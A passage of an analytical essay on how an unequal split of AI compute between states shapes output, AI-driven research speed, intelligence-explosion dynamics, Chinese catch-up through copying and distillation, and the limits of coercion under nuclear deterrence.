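In Epoch AI's terms, Heim assumes that T is equal. His ten-to-one lead in compute then gives ten times the output, whereas it would give a hundred times with separate models and c = 1. The number of AI workers is therefore a reason to expect output proportional to compute. Heim expects a more than proportional advantage because the larger country can also spread its fixed costs more widely and its economic gains compound over time.

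Company spending figures fit the point about fixed costs. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. For Z.ai, a Chinese developer, the figures are $180 million and about $10 million. Anthropic spent 36 times as much as Z.ai on compute overall, but roughly 270 times as much on inference. Z.ai may have spent less on inference partly because it has fewer customers.

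On a single problem, more workers of equal ability usually bring less than proportional results. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 10 copies have a 65% chance of solving the problem and 100 copies are almost certain to, so ten times as many copies give only about 1.5 times the chance. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the gain is nearly proportional, from 1% with 10 copies to 9.5% with 100. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent and extra copies help less. Epoch AI acknowledges that its assumption that output grows in proportion to the number of AI workers is unrealistic.

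Being first can matter more than succeeding eventually. If two states search for the same software flaw, and each copy of their AI models has the same small chance of finding it each hour, a state with a tenth of the copies finds it first a tenth of the time, exactly in proportion to its share.

A deadline can make the number of AI copies a state runs matter more. If a state has a week to check its critical software and the work takes a million copies a week, a state with 100,000 copies would need ten weeks and miss the deadline. The number of copies could also matter more if AI agents could disable each other, as ships do in Lanchester's equations.

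Counting chips can overstate how many agents the smaller state can run. The state with no Blackwell chips had 10% of world compute but only about 5% of the capacity to run agents, so it would produce about 5% of the output even with the same model as everyone else. If it also had to train its own model, its share of output would be about 0.6% at c = 1.

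## AI-driven research and the growth of an initial lead

The lags and output shares above are mostly based on the assumption that better methods reach everyone at the same rate. The third premise of the case against proportionality drops that assumption. If AI systems do the work of improving AI, or of expanding an economy, the holder with more of them improves faster. A modest lead could then grow even if both sides kept to an agreed split of compute.

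### When larger economies grow faster

Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and steady exponential growth at the same rate leaves the ratios between them alone. Forethought argues that AI could end this stability by removing a limit on labour. A rich country can't quickly turn its profits into more adults, but it could turn them into chips and robots that do the work of adults. Those would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. (Forethought concedes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.)

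In Forethought's hyperbolic equation, Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of their combined output, and k is 1. The second column converts t to years, assuming the larger country's first doubling takes ten years.

| t | Years | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
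| 1 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 19 | 15 | 1.11 | 93% |

At t = 1.67, the equation predicts infinite output for the larger country, while the smaller country's output has only tripled. Real output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail before then.

Rearranging the growth equation as 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt shows that the smaller country reaches any given output a fixed time after the larger one, in this case 1/0.4 − 1/0.6 = 0.83 units, or ten years. The ratio of their outputs still rises sharply, because ten years of growth adds 50% to output at the start and far more later on. If growth levels off at some technological ceiling, the smaller country reaches it too, ten years later. Forethought agrees that such a lead would be temporary unless the leader used it to take something it could keep permanently. Its example is energy in space, since less than a billionth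 of the sun's output reaches Earth.

Epoch AI gets accelerating growth from chips alone. In its toy economy AI systems make chips, and all the new chips go back to work, a fraction q in training and the rest in inference. With K chips and accumulated training compute T,

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c and dT/dt = q × K

where c is the rate at which training compute substitutes for inference compute. More chips allow more training, and better-trained models make chips faster. Epoch AI says informally that each doubling of chips also doubles training compute, which would double the growth rate when c is 1. Its equations imply a weaker effect. Once growth is well under way, accumulated training compute rises only as the square root of the chip stock, so each doubling of chips raises the growth rate by about 41%. Growth still accelerates. An agreement that fixed shares of chips would block this particular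 route, but a lead could still grow through robots, factories and power stations.

Trade weakens the argument, because a country that trades can draw on other countries' output. In Forethought's example, the United States has about 25% of world output when fast growth begins, and the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. To pull away from the rest, a country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Forethought thinks the United States could reach it on its own by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so the comparison presumably applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

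Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about printing circuits before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought replies that if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with over half the total would still have over half and still be on course to outgrow the rest. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get terms that preserved its lead. Forethought adds that economic dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth.

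How much growth a leader loses by breaking off trade depends heavily on timing. Under the hyperbolic equation, recovering from a fall to a third takes four times as long as the next doubling would have taken. Recovery would take about a month if the economy had been about to double in a week, but forty years if it had been about to double in ten. In the slower case, the split would also have tripled the lag between the two countries. A leader that broke off trade early would therefore give up decades of growth for a lead that became useful only at the end.

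### How a split sets the pace of research

Software can improve without any new chips, and much faster than factories can multiply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a standard model of AI systems doing AI research:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much work the software gets out of a chip, and C is the compute devoted to research. Their product is the amount of AI labour, and the constant δ sets how productive that labour is. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The higher β is, the faster discoveries become harder to find.

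The time a holder needs to improve its software from A₀ to A₁ is

t = 1 / (δC^λ) × ∫ dA / A^(1 + λ − β)

with the integral running from A₀ to A₁. Two holders who start with the same software have the same integral, so only C separates them. The smaller one takes (C₁/C₂)^λ times as long to reach any level. This is true whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because the function of A cancels out.

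The table shows how far behind the smaller holder is when it reaches a level that took the larger one 12 months. The λ value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

| Compute ratio | Smaller holder's time relative to larger's, λ = 0.5 | Lag, λ = 0.5 | Lag, λ = 1 | Lag, λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.22 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 to 1 | 1.73 | 9 months | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| 7 to 1 | 2.65 | 20 months | 6 years | 14 years |
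| 9 to 1 | 3 | 2 years | 8 years | 21 years |

The lag from AI-driven research is proportional to the time the leader needs to develop a capability, whereas the lag from growing training runs was the same for easy and hard capabilities. With λ at 0.5, a holder with a ninth of the leader's compute is six months behind on a capability that takes the leader three months, and eight years behind on one that takes the leader four years.

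The split of compute therefore sets how fast each side progresses relative to the other, and the value of being faster depends on what the leader can do before its rival reaches the same capability. If new weapons take two years to build, a 60/40 split gives the leader a three-month head start on building them. A 90/10 split gives it just enough time to finish them before its rival has the underlying capability.

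The smaller holder does worst when chip stocks are fixed. If both stocks instead grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does, the smaller holder's research soon gets as much compute as the leader's had at the start. With λ at 0.5, this growth cuts the smaller holder's lag from about 3 months to 2 for a 60/40 split, from about 9 to 6 for a 3 to 1 split, and from about 24 to 13 for a 9 to 1 split. Freezing chips at agreed shares would therefore widen the gap in research as well as in training.

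These figures also assume that both holders devote the same fraction of their chips to research and that neither copies the other. The most doubtful input is λ. In Ord's model it can't exceed 1, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.40, an average of published estimates for three subfields of AI. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with people and machines duplicating each other's work. The estimates measure the number of researchers by counting authors who publish in a subfield. That misses people in neighbouring fields, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it could bias the results in either direction.

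Research that must be done in sequence would push λ the other way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limit on how much research can run in parallel as a separate influence on whether AI progress takes off. If adding researchers stopped helping beyond some number, and both holders had more than that, the larger holder's extra chips would not speed up its research.

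Waiting for training runs and tests to finish has a similar effect. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Suppose half of the leader's 12 months goes on runs and tests that take the same time for everyone. With a compute ratio of 9 to 1 and λ of 0.5, the smaller holder takes three times as long on the other half only. It finishes in 24 months instead of 36, so it is one year behind the leader instead of two.

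### When progress speeds itself up

A software intelligence explosion needs research to pay for itself. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Meanwhile, the remaining discoveries get harder. The balance between the two is the return to research effort,

r = λ / β

which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each round of improvements more than pays for the next one and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, growth slows down, though software keeps getting better.

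Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical data that these feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems do the research. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields, which are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The underlying data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the additional compute. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

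If AI research were fully automated, the starting workforce would be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than current models. On the central estimate, a rival with a ninth of OpenAI's compute could run about 2 million, while a leading laboratory today employs thousands of people.

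Chan and colleagues then estimate how fast an explosion would be. Better software alone currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. On their averages, each doubling would take 76% as long as the previous one, so after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

With the same acceleration, a 60/40 split and λ at 0.5, the leader's software efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months and the smaller holder's doubles five times. The leader's software is then 16 times as efficient as its rival's, and because it also has 1.5 times the chips, it has 24 times the AI labour. If progress had not accelerated, and the leader's efficiency had kept doubling every 4.5 months, its software would be only 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's at that point. With the acceleration, though, the smaller holder completes its ninth doubling less than four months after the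 leader. An explosion therefore makes the gap very wide but fairly brief, unless the leader uses those months to keep its rival from catching up.

Research feedback can enlarge a lead even when it is too weak to cause an explosion. If r is below 1 and both holders keep their chips, Ord's equation implies that the ratio of their AI labour eventually settles at the ratio of their chips raised to the power 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, a 60/40 split of chips leads to a split of about 69/31 in AI labour. With r at 0.8, the labour split becomes 88/12, although getting there would take a long time. Research feedback alone can therefore produce a decisiveness exponent of 2 or 5.

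Ord mainly examines how the most extreme growth models behave near their limit. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. He shows that this result depends on the formula, because if dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), growth is much faster than exponential but A stays finite at every date. For A to become infinite at a definite date, the time an AI system takes to produce its successor would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, and in practice some step will stop getting shorter. Ord still expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

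### Work that still needs people

All of these calculations assume that AI can do all of the research. As long as some research still needs people, a large lead in chips may give little advantage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a model around this limit. Tadepalli objects to treating enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one, since that implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

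In his model research consists of many tasks, of which AI can do a fraction α. If human researchers number L, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. His central value for σ is 0.61. With 26% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 2.2 times what the humans could do alone. With 90% automated, it is more than 360 times.

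In the same model, the advantage from a larger compute share depends on how much research is automated. Suppose two states have equal numbers of human researchers, but the smaller state has as much AI labour as human labour and the larger has nine times as much AI labour as the smaller. With 26% of tasks automated, the larger state's research capacity is only 21% higher, because the smaller state's researchers nearly make up for its lack of chips. With 90% automated, it is five times as high. A compute ratio that seemed tolerable when the states signed an agreement could therefore leave the smaller state much further behind as automation advanced, even if neither state's chip count changed.

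According to Tadepalli, an explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't slow down the rest of the work. The compute needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough, because otherwise automating more tasks just divides the same chips among more of them. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, and both must exceed 1. A return of 1.07 means that doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain required. The 95% range for this second estimate is 0.45 to 2.52.

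Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations Tadepalli ran over the uncertain inputs. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, which AI researchers use in large quantities.

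### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test new training methods, which can mean training models with them, so a million AI researchers without the compute to run experiments might achieve little. More thought might make up for fewer experiments, for instance through better designs or by learning more from small trials. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between research labour and compute is above 1, each can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either eventually halts progress.

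Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and research labour can substitute for each other from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each firm's research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If firms switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the two must be good substitutes.

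Whitfill and Wu's results depend on how they count compute. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which means the two are strong substitutes. But frontier models were growing, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more compute every year. When they counted the number of these experiments a firm could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

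Under the first estimate, an explosion still depends on r exceeding 1, but under the second it requires each discovery to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider the second condition fairly implausible, because today's human researchers would then already be enough to set off an explosion.

The data can't settle the matter. They include only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from salespeople. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would mean that research used much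 more compute than training. The exact ratio matters less than whether it stayed constant, and Whitfill and Wu admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and AI might improve these extrapolations. But some methods work well only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them.

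The need for experiments, usually raised as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, should not reassure a state with a small share of compute. If experiments limit progress, a state with a ninth of its rival's chips can run only a ninth as many at a given scale, however many AI researchers it has. It could run as many as its rival by making each one a ninth of the size, but it would then be learning how to build smaller models. A shortage of compute would slow both sides, but the side with more chips would keep its advantage.

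### Research automation in 2026

AI companies have automated coding much further than research as a whole. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. AI completed a much smaller share of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, though that share rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided this work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks still need people. Those tasks determine how much a larger supply of chips would help.

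By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter. More compute may explain part of that record, and neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

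*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for the process to continue without more chips or people. It measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By its estimate, doubling the efficiency of training methods raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate without more chips or people, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research productivity, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

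According to the paper, the actual gain is at most about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies disagreed about whether AI helped programmers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers' estimate is too high, according to the paper, and because coding is only part of research.

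The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumptions that training methods become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. But the paper lists another estimate, which includes improvements beyond initial training, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. The paper's conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

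The gain per point also seems to be increasing. The paper cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. It also cites OpenAI, which reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

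Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to work that computers can check quickly, such as programming, mathematics and making AI itself more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this as more likely in the near term than rapid progress in everything. AI that quickly got better at optimising its own code might still need slow laboratory results to get better at biology. If compute were split unequally, the holder of the smaller share would then fall behind first in software, including tools for attacking and defending networks, and more slowly in fields that depend on physical experiments.

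## How far the smaller holder catches up by copying

China is the best available test of how well a country with a small share of compute can keep up. It has about a tenth as much compute as the United States, counting the chips its companies rent or smuggle, yet its best models have stayed within months of the American ones. The test isn't clean, because the two countries also differ in money, talent and energy supply, and nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without American models to learn from.

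### Measured lags

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI's newer figure of four months covers the period since January 2026 and compares open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones.

Epoch AI also gives the open-weight gap as 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points. A four-month lag is consistent with an 8-point gap only if the frontier was moving unusually fast, so four months is probably the low end.

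The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), found a longer lag, putting DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Developers could not have trained on the questions in two of them, which makes the result harder to inflate than a score on public tests. However, the department also runs the export controls, which may give it a stake in the result.

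The UK's AI Security Institute measured the gap in cyber skills, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported the results in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). On 70 tests of narrow cyber abilities, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closest to an American model released 4.3 months earlier. The institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports Epoch AI's figure for Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3.

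| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber (Import AI) | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber (Barry) | 6–7 months |

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which briefly seemed to nearly close the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models in a test of web design, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. K3 ranked third in the world on a general index that month but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology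 gap with US* (2026). A lag measured on release day therefore understates how far behind the follower usually is.

K3 was also much weaker in some fields than in others. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's cyber ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

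### What the compute ratio alone predicts

The delay formula gives a lag of 12 months for a compute ratio of 10 to 1, if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Most measured lags are between four and eight months. By the same formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 3.8 to 1, and a four-month lag to 2.2 to 1. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had between a quarter and a half of America's compute.

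Copying may explain only part of the difference. American compute is split among competing companies, so a Chinese laboratory may face a smaller gap than the national totals suggest. Chinese developers also have ideas of their own, though American developers have made several things easier for them.

### How followers catch up

The simplest way to copy is to use what the leader publishes. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, with a graph showing that it performed better with more inference compute. Forethought thinks this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because other developers could see which research direction would work. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The delay formula already assumes that new methods reach both sides at once, so publication helps explain why the lag isn't longer than 12 months, but not why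 it is shorter.

Distillation can further shorten the time a smaller holder needs to catch up. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model learns from solutions that the stronger model's developer found through expensive trial and error. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, according to The Korea Times.

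A distilled model learns only what its developer asks about and the stronger model answers. That may be why K3 did so badly at attacking software, since American developers try to stop their models from helping with it. The Decoder also suggests distillation as an explanation. The follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. A leader can lengthen this wait by restricting access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

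Stealing a model's parameters would avoid most of this wait. K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone can download K3 legally, but a thief who copied a closed model of similar size would have a finished model without training it, though not necessarily the knowledge to build the next one. ChinaTalk describes parameter theft as a possibility, not an established part of China's progress, but raises the question of whether losing rented chips will make Chinese laboratories try harder to steal parameters.

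Even without theft, repeating a result can take far less compute than achieving it first. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 got a slightly higher score in January 2026 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, one eighty-sixth as many. If methods improve threefold a year, ordinary progress over those six and a half months would account for less than a twofold reduction in compute.

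The comparison with Grok 4 makes Moonshot look too efficient, because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its score. The estimate of that compute is also speculative. GPT-5 is a fairer benchmark. It scored slightly higher than K2.5 and used about 11 times as much compute, by another speculative estimate. Ordinary progress explains only part of that gap. The remaining factor of nearly seven could come from distillation, better data or a more efficient design. The follower may save even more compute on experiments, which use far more than the final training run, because it already knows which methods worked.

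### Rented chips and compute delay

Rented and smuggled chips help China differently, by giving its developers more compute than Chinese factories can supply. If China had only Chinese-designed chips, the American lead would be 30 to 1, and the delay formula would give a delay of 18 months instead of 12. According to ChinaTalk, an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

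ChinaTalk has modelled how the November 2026 rule on rented compute might affect this supply. It measures the effect as compute delay, which is how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because frontier training needs large ones. Chinese companies rent a third of this compute, or roughly 1.2 million H100s, which is about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

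ChinaTalk estimates that China's frontier compute will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of the rented compute that the rule stops. If the relationship is roughly linear, stopping half of the rented compute would put China five or six months further behind.

The largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop, which explains about half the spread in the results. That depends on what the rule covers, how many licences the Commerce Department approves and how many chips get through anyway. ChinaTalk welcomes the rule but doubts that the department will enforce it vigorously. US authorities are already criminally investigating Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and ChinaTalk cites the case as evidence that chips leak through existing channels.

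ChinaTalk also expects the gap between models to be narrower than the gap between chip stocks, because followers can learn from the leader, distil its models or perhaps steal them. The rule would still limit what followers could do with those models, since running them for many users takes a lot of chips.

### Loopholes or lasting catch-up

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China stays close through two loopholes: access to American chips, by smuggling or through foreign data centres, and distillation, which Anthropic says Chinese laboratories carry out through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own data pipelines. Anthropic thinks the United States could close both loopholes, and that doing so could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

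Anthropic sells the models it accuses Chinese companies of copying, and the measures it proposes would weaken competitors that charge much less. It doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is plausible, since Anthropic cites a study that gives the United States about 11 times China's compute under tighter controls, and the delay formula converts that ratio to 12 or 13 months. The same ratio would give 24 months only if growth in effective compute slowed from tenfold to about 3.3-fold a year, or if American laboratories kept better methods to themselves. Anthropic expects something like the latter, because it thinks a lead in compute produces a lead in methods.

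In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) makes a less dramatic forecast that export controls and the crackdown on distillation will leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be only slightly longer than their average lag since 2023.

Others think China's progress will last. In July, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine. He attributes K3 to competent work on known problems such as data, algorithms and training environments. If he is right, a crackdown on distillation would remove only part of what keeps Chinese laboratories close.

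Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to investors, likewise attributes China's gains to its expertise and its skill at making models run well on domestic chips. He reports that the US lead in benchmark scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% after September, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would be ahead in about a year. That seems unlikely if they are catching up largely by copying, because copying can't take them past the models they copy. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has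 called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

The narrowing gap in 2026 fits both explanations, because China's access to foreign compute grew at the same time. By ChinaTalk's count, overseas sites with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October. The new rule may provide better evidence if Washington enforces it and stops most distillation. Anthropic's explanation will then look weak if Chinese models are still only four months behind at the end of 2027, and strong if they are a year behind. Without serious enforcement, the argument will probably continue.

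### Copying after AI takes over research

All of this copying has happened while people still do most AI research. Forethought expects technology to keep spreading even after AI takes over that research, mainly because the leader will want to trade. Advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build new robots, which local engineers could then take apart.

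A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. This is one reason Forethought doubts that a leader would make the effort.

The main objection is that people copy at human speed. If AI systems make years of progress in a few months, engineers who need six months to understand a new product will end up copying an obsolete one. Secrets may also become easier to keep. Thousands of employees can leak or change jobs, but if AI systems do the research, very few people need to know the details, and a foreign intelligence service has hardly anyone to recruit. Hacking could get harder too, if the leader's AI is better at defending networks than the follower's is at attacking them.

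The same short lag leaves the follower much further behind in capability when progress is faster. At today's rate, four months of progress adds about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be about 47 points, which is larger than the 32-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. To keep the gap at 5 points, the follower would have to copy each advance in about 12 days.

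The smaller holder might catch up by copying if AI did the copying as well. Someone working from a finished product or a published result has clues that the inventor lacked, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention when both sides have equally good systems. But the smaller holder's systems would be months behind, and it would have fewer chips to run them on. The outcome depends on how much worse its AI is while progress is fast and how long that lasts. The smaller holder can still catch up if progress slows after a year, but if fast progress continues for several years, it may never get close enough for its copies to matter.

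A leader could probably prevent some kinds of copying more easily than others. If it sells robots, it can't stop buyers from examining them, but it can keep the AI that designed them private. It could stop distillation by withholding its best models, and a company whose chips do valuable research might not want to use them to serve customers anyway. A follower could therefore obtain many of the leader's products while falling further behind in AI.

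### What benchmark lags leave out

Percentage gaps on benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is. Stanford's *AI Index Report* found a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% comes from LiveBench, a general test on which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more. Scores also get closer together as models approach the maximum. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring every generation of models on the same set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark suits the models of its time.

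Developers can also train for the tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Lambert thinks that GLM-5.3's scores are genuine but that the model is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its American rivals. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, based partly on private questions, is longer than most of the others, as one would expect if public scores overstate what Chinese models can do.

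The largest omission from benchmark comparisons is the scale of deployment, because a model gets the same score whether its owner can run a thousand copies or ten million. If China matched an American model after four months, it would still have only about a tenth as much compute as the US to run it on. That would hardly matter for some tasks, but for searching every important network for flaws, it could matter more than the four-month delay.

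Smaller holders can download a published model but may still lack the chips to run it. Mozilla's recommended setup for K3 uses at least 64 AI chips, more than most people who download it will have. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top open model on the index Mozilla uses, so a holder with one server is further behind than the headline lag suggests.

On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. But providers of closed models took 96% of the model revenue there between May and September 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but Chinese models can be popular without earning their makers enough to buy many more chips.

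A country can also make up for some of its compute shortage by using its models sooner. Anthropic concedes that China could overcome having slightly weaker models if its companies and security services adopted AI faster than their American counterparts.

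## From AI capability to coercion, deterrence and leverage

A state can use AI against a rival to defeat it, to deter it, or to withhold something it needs. A lead in AI matters most for defeating a rival. When two armies send AI-guided drones against each other, the side with more and better drones usually wins. A state far behind its rival may still be able to deter it, because a deterrent only has to make an attack do the attacker more harm than good. Withholding works if the rival can't quickly replace what it loses, and the withholding state may need hardly any AI of its own.

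### The nuclear limit on coercion

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of how a state can deter a stronger rival. A state with a secure second strike could suffer a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that this ability limits what any lead in AI can achieve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't make Russia give up anything it considers vital, because Russia could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

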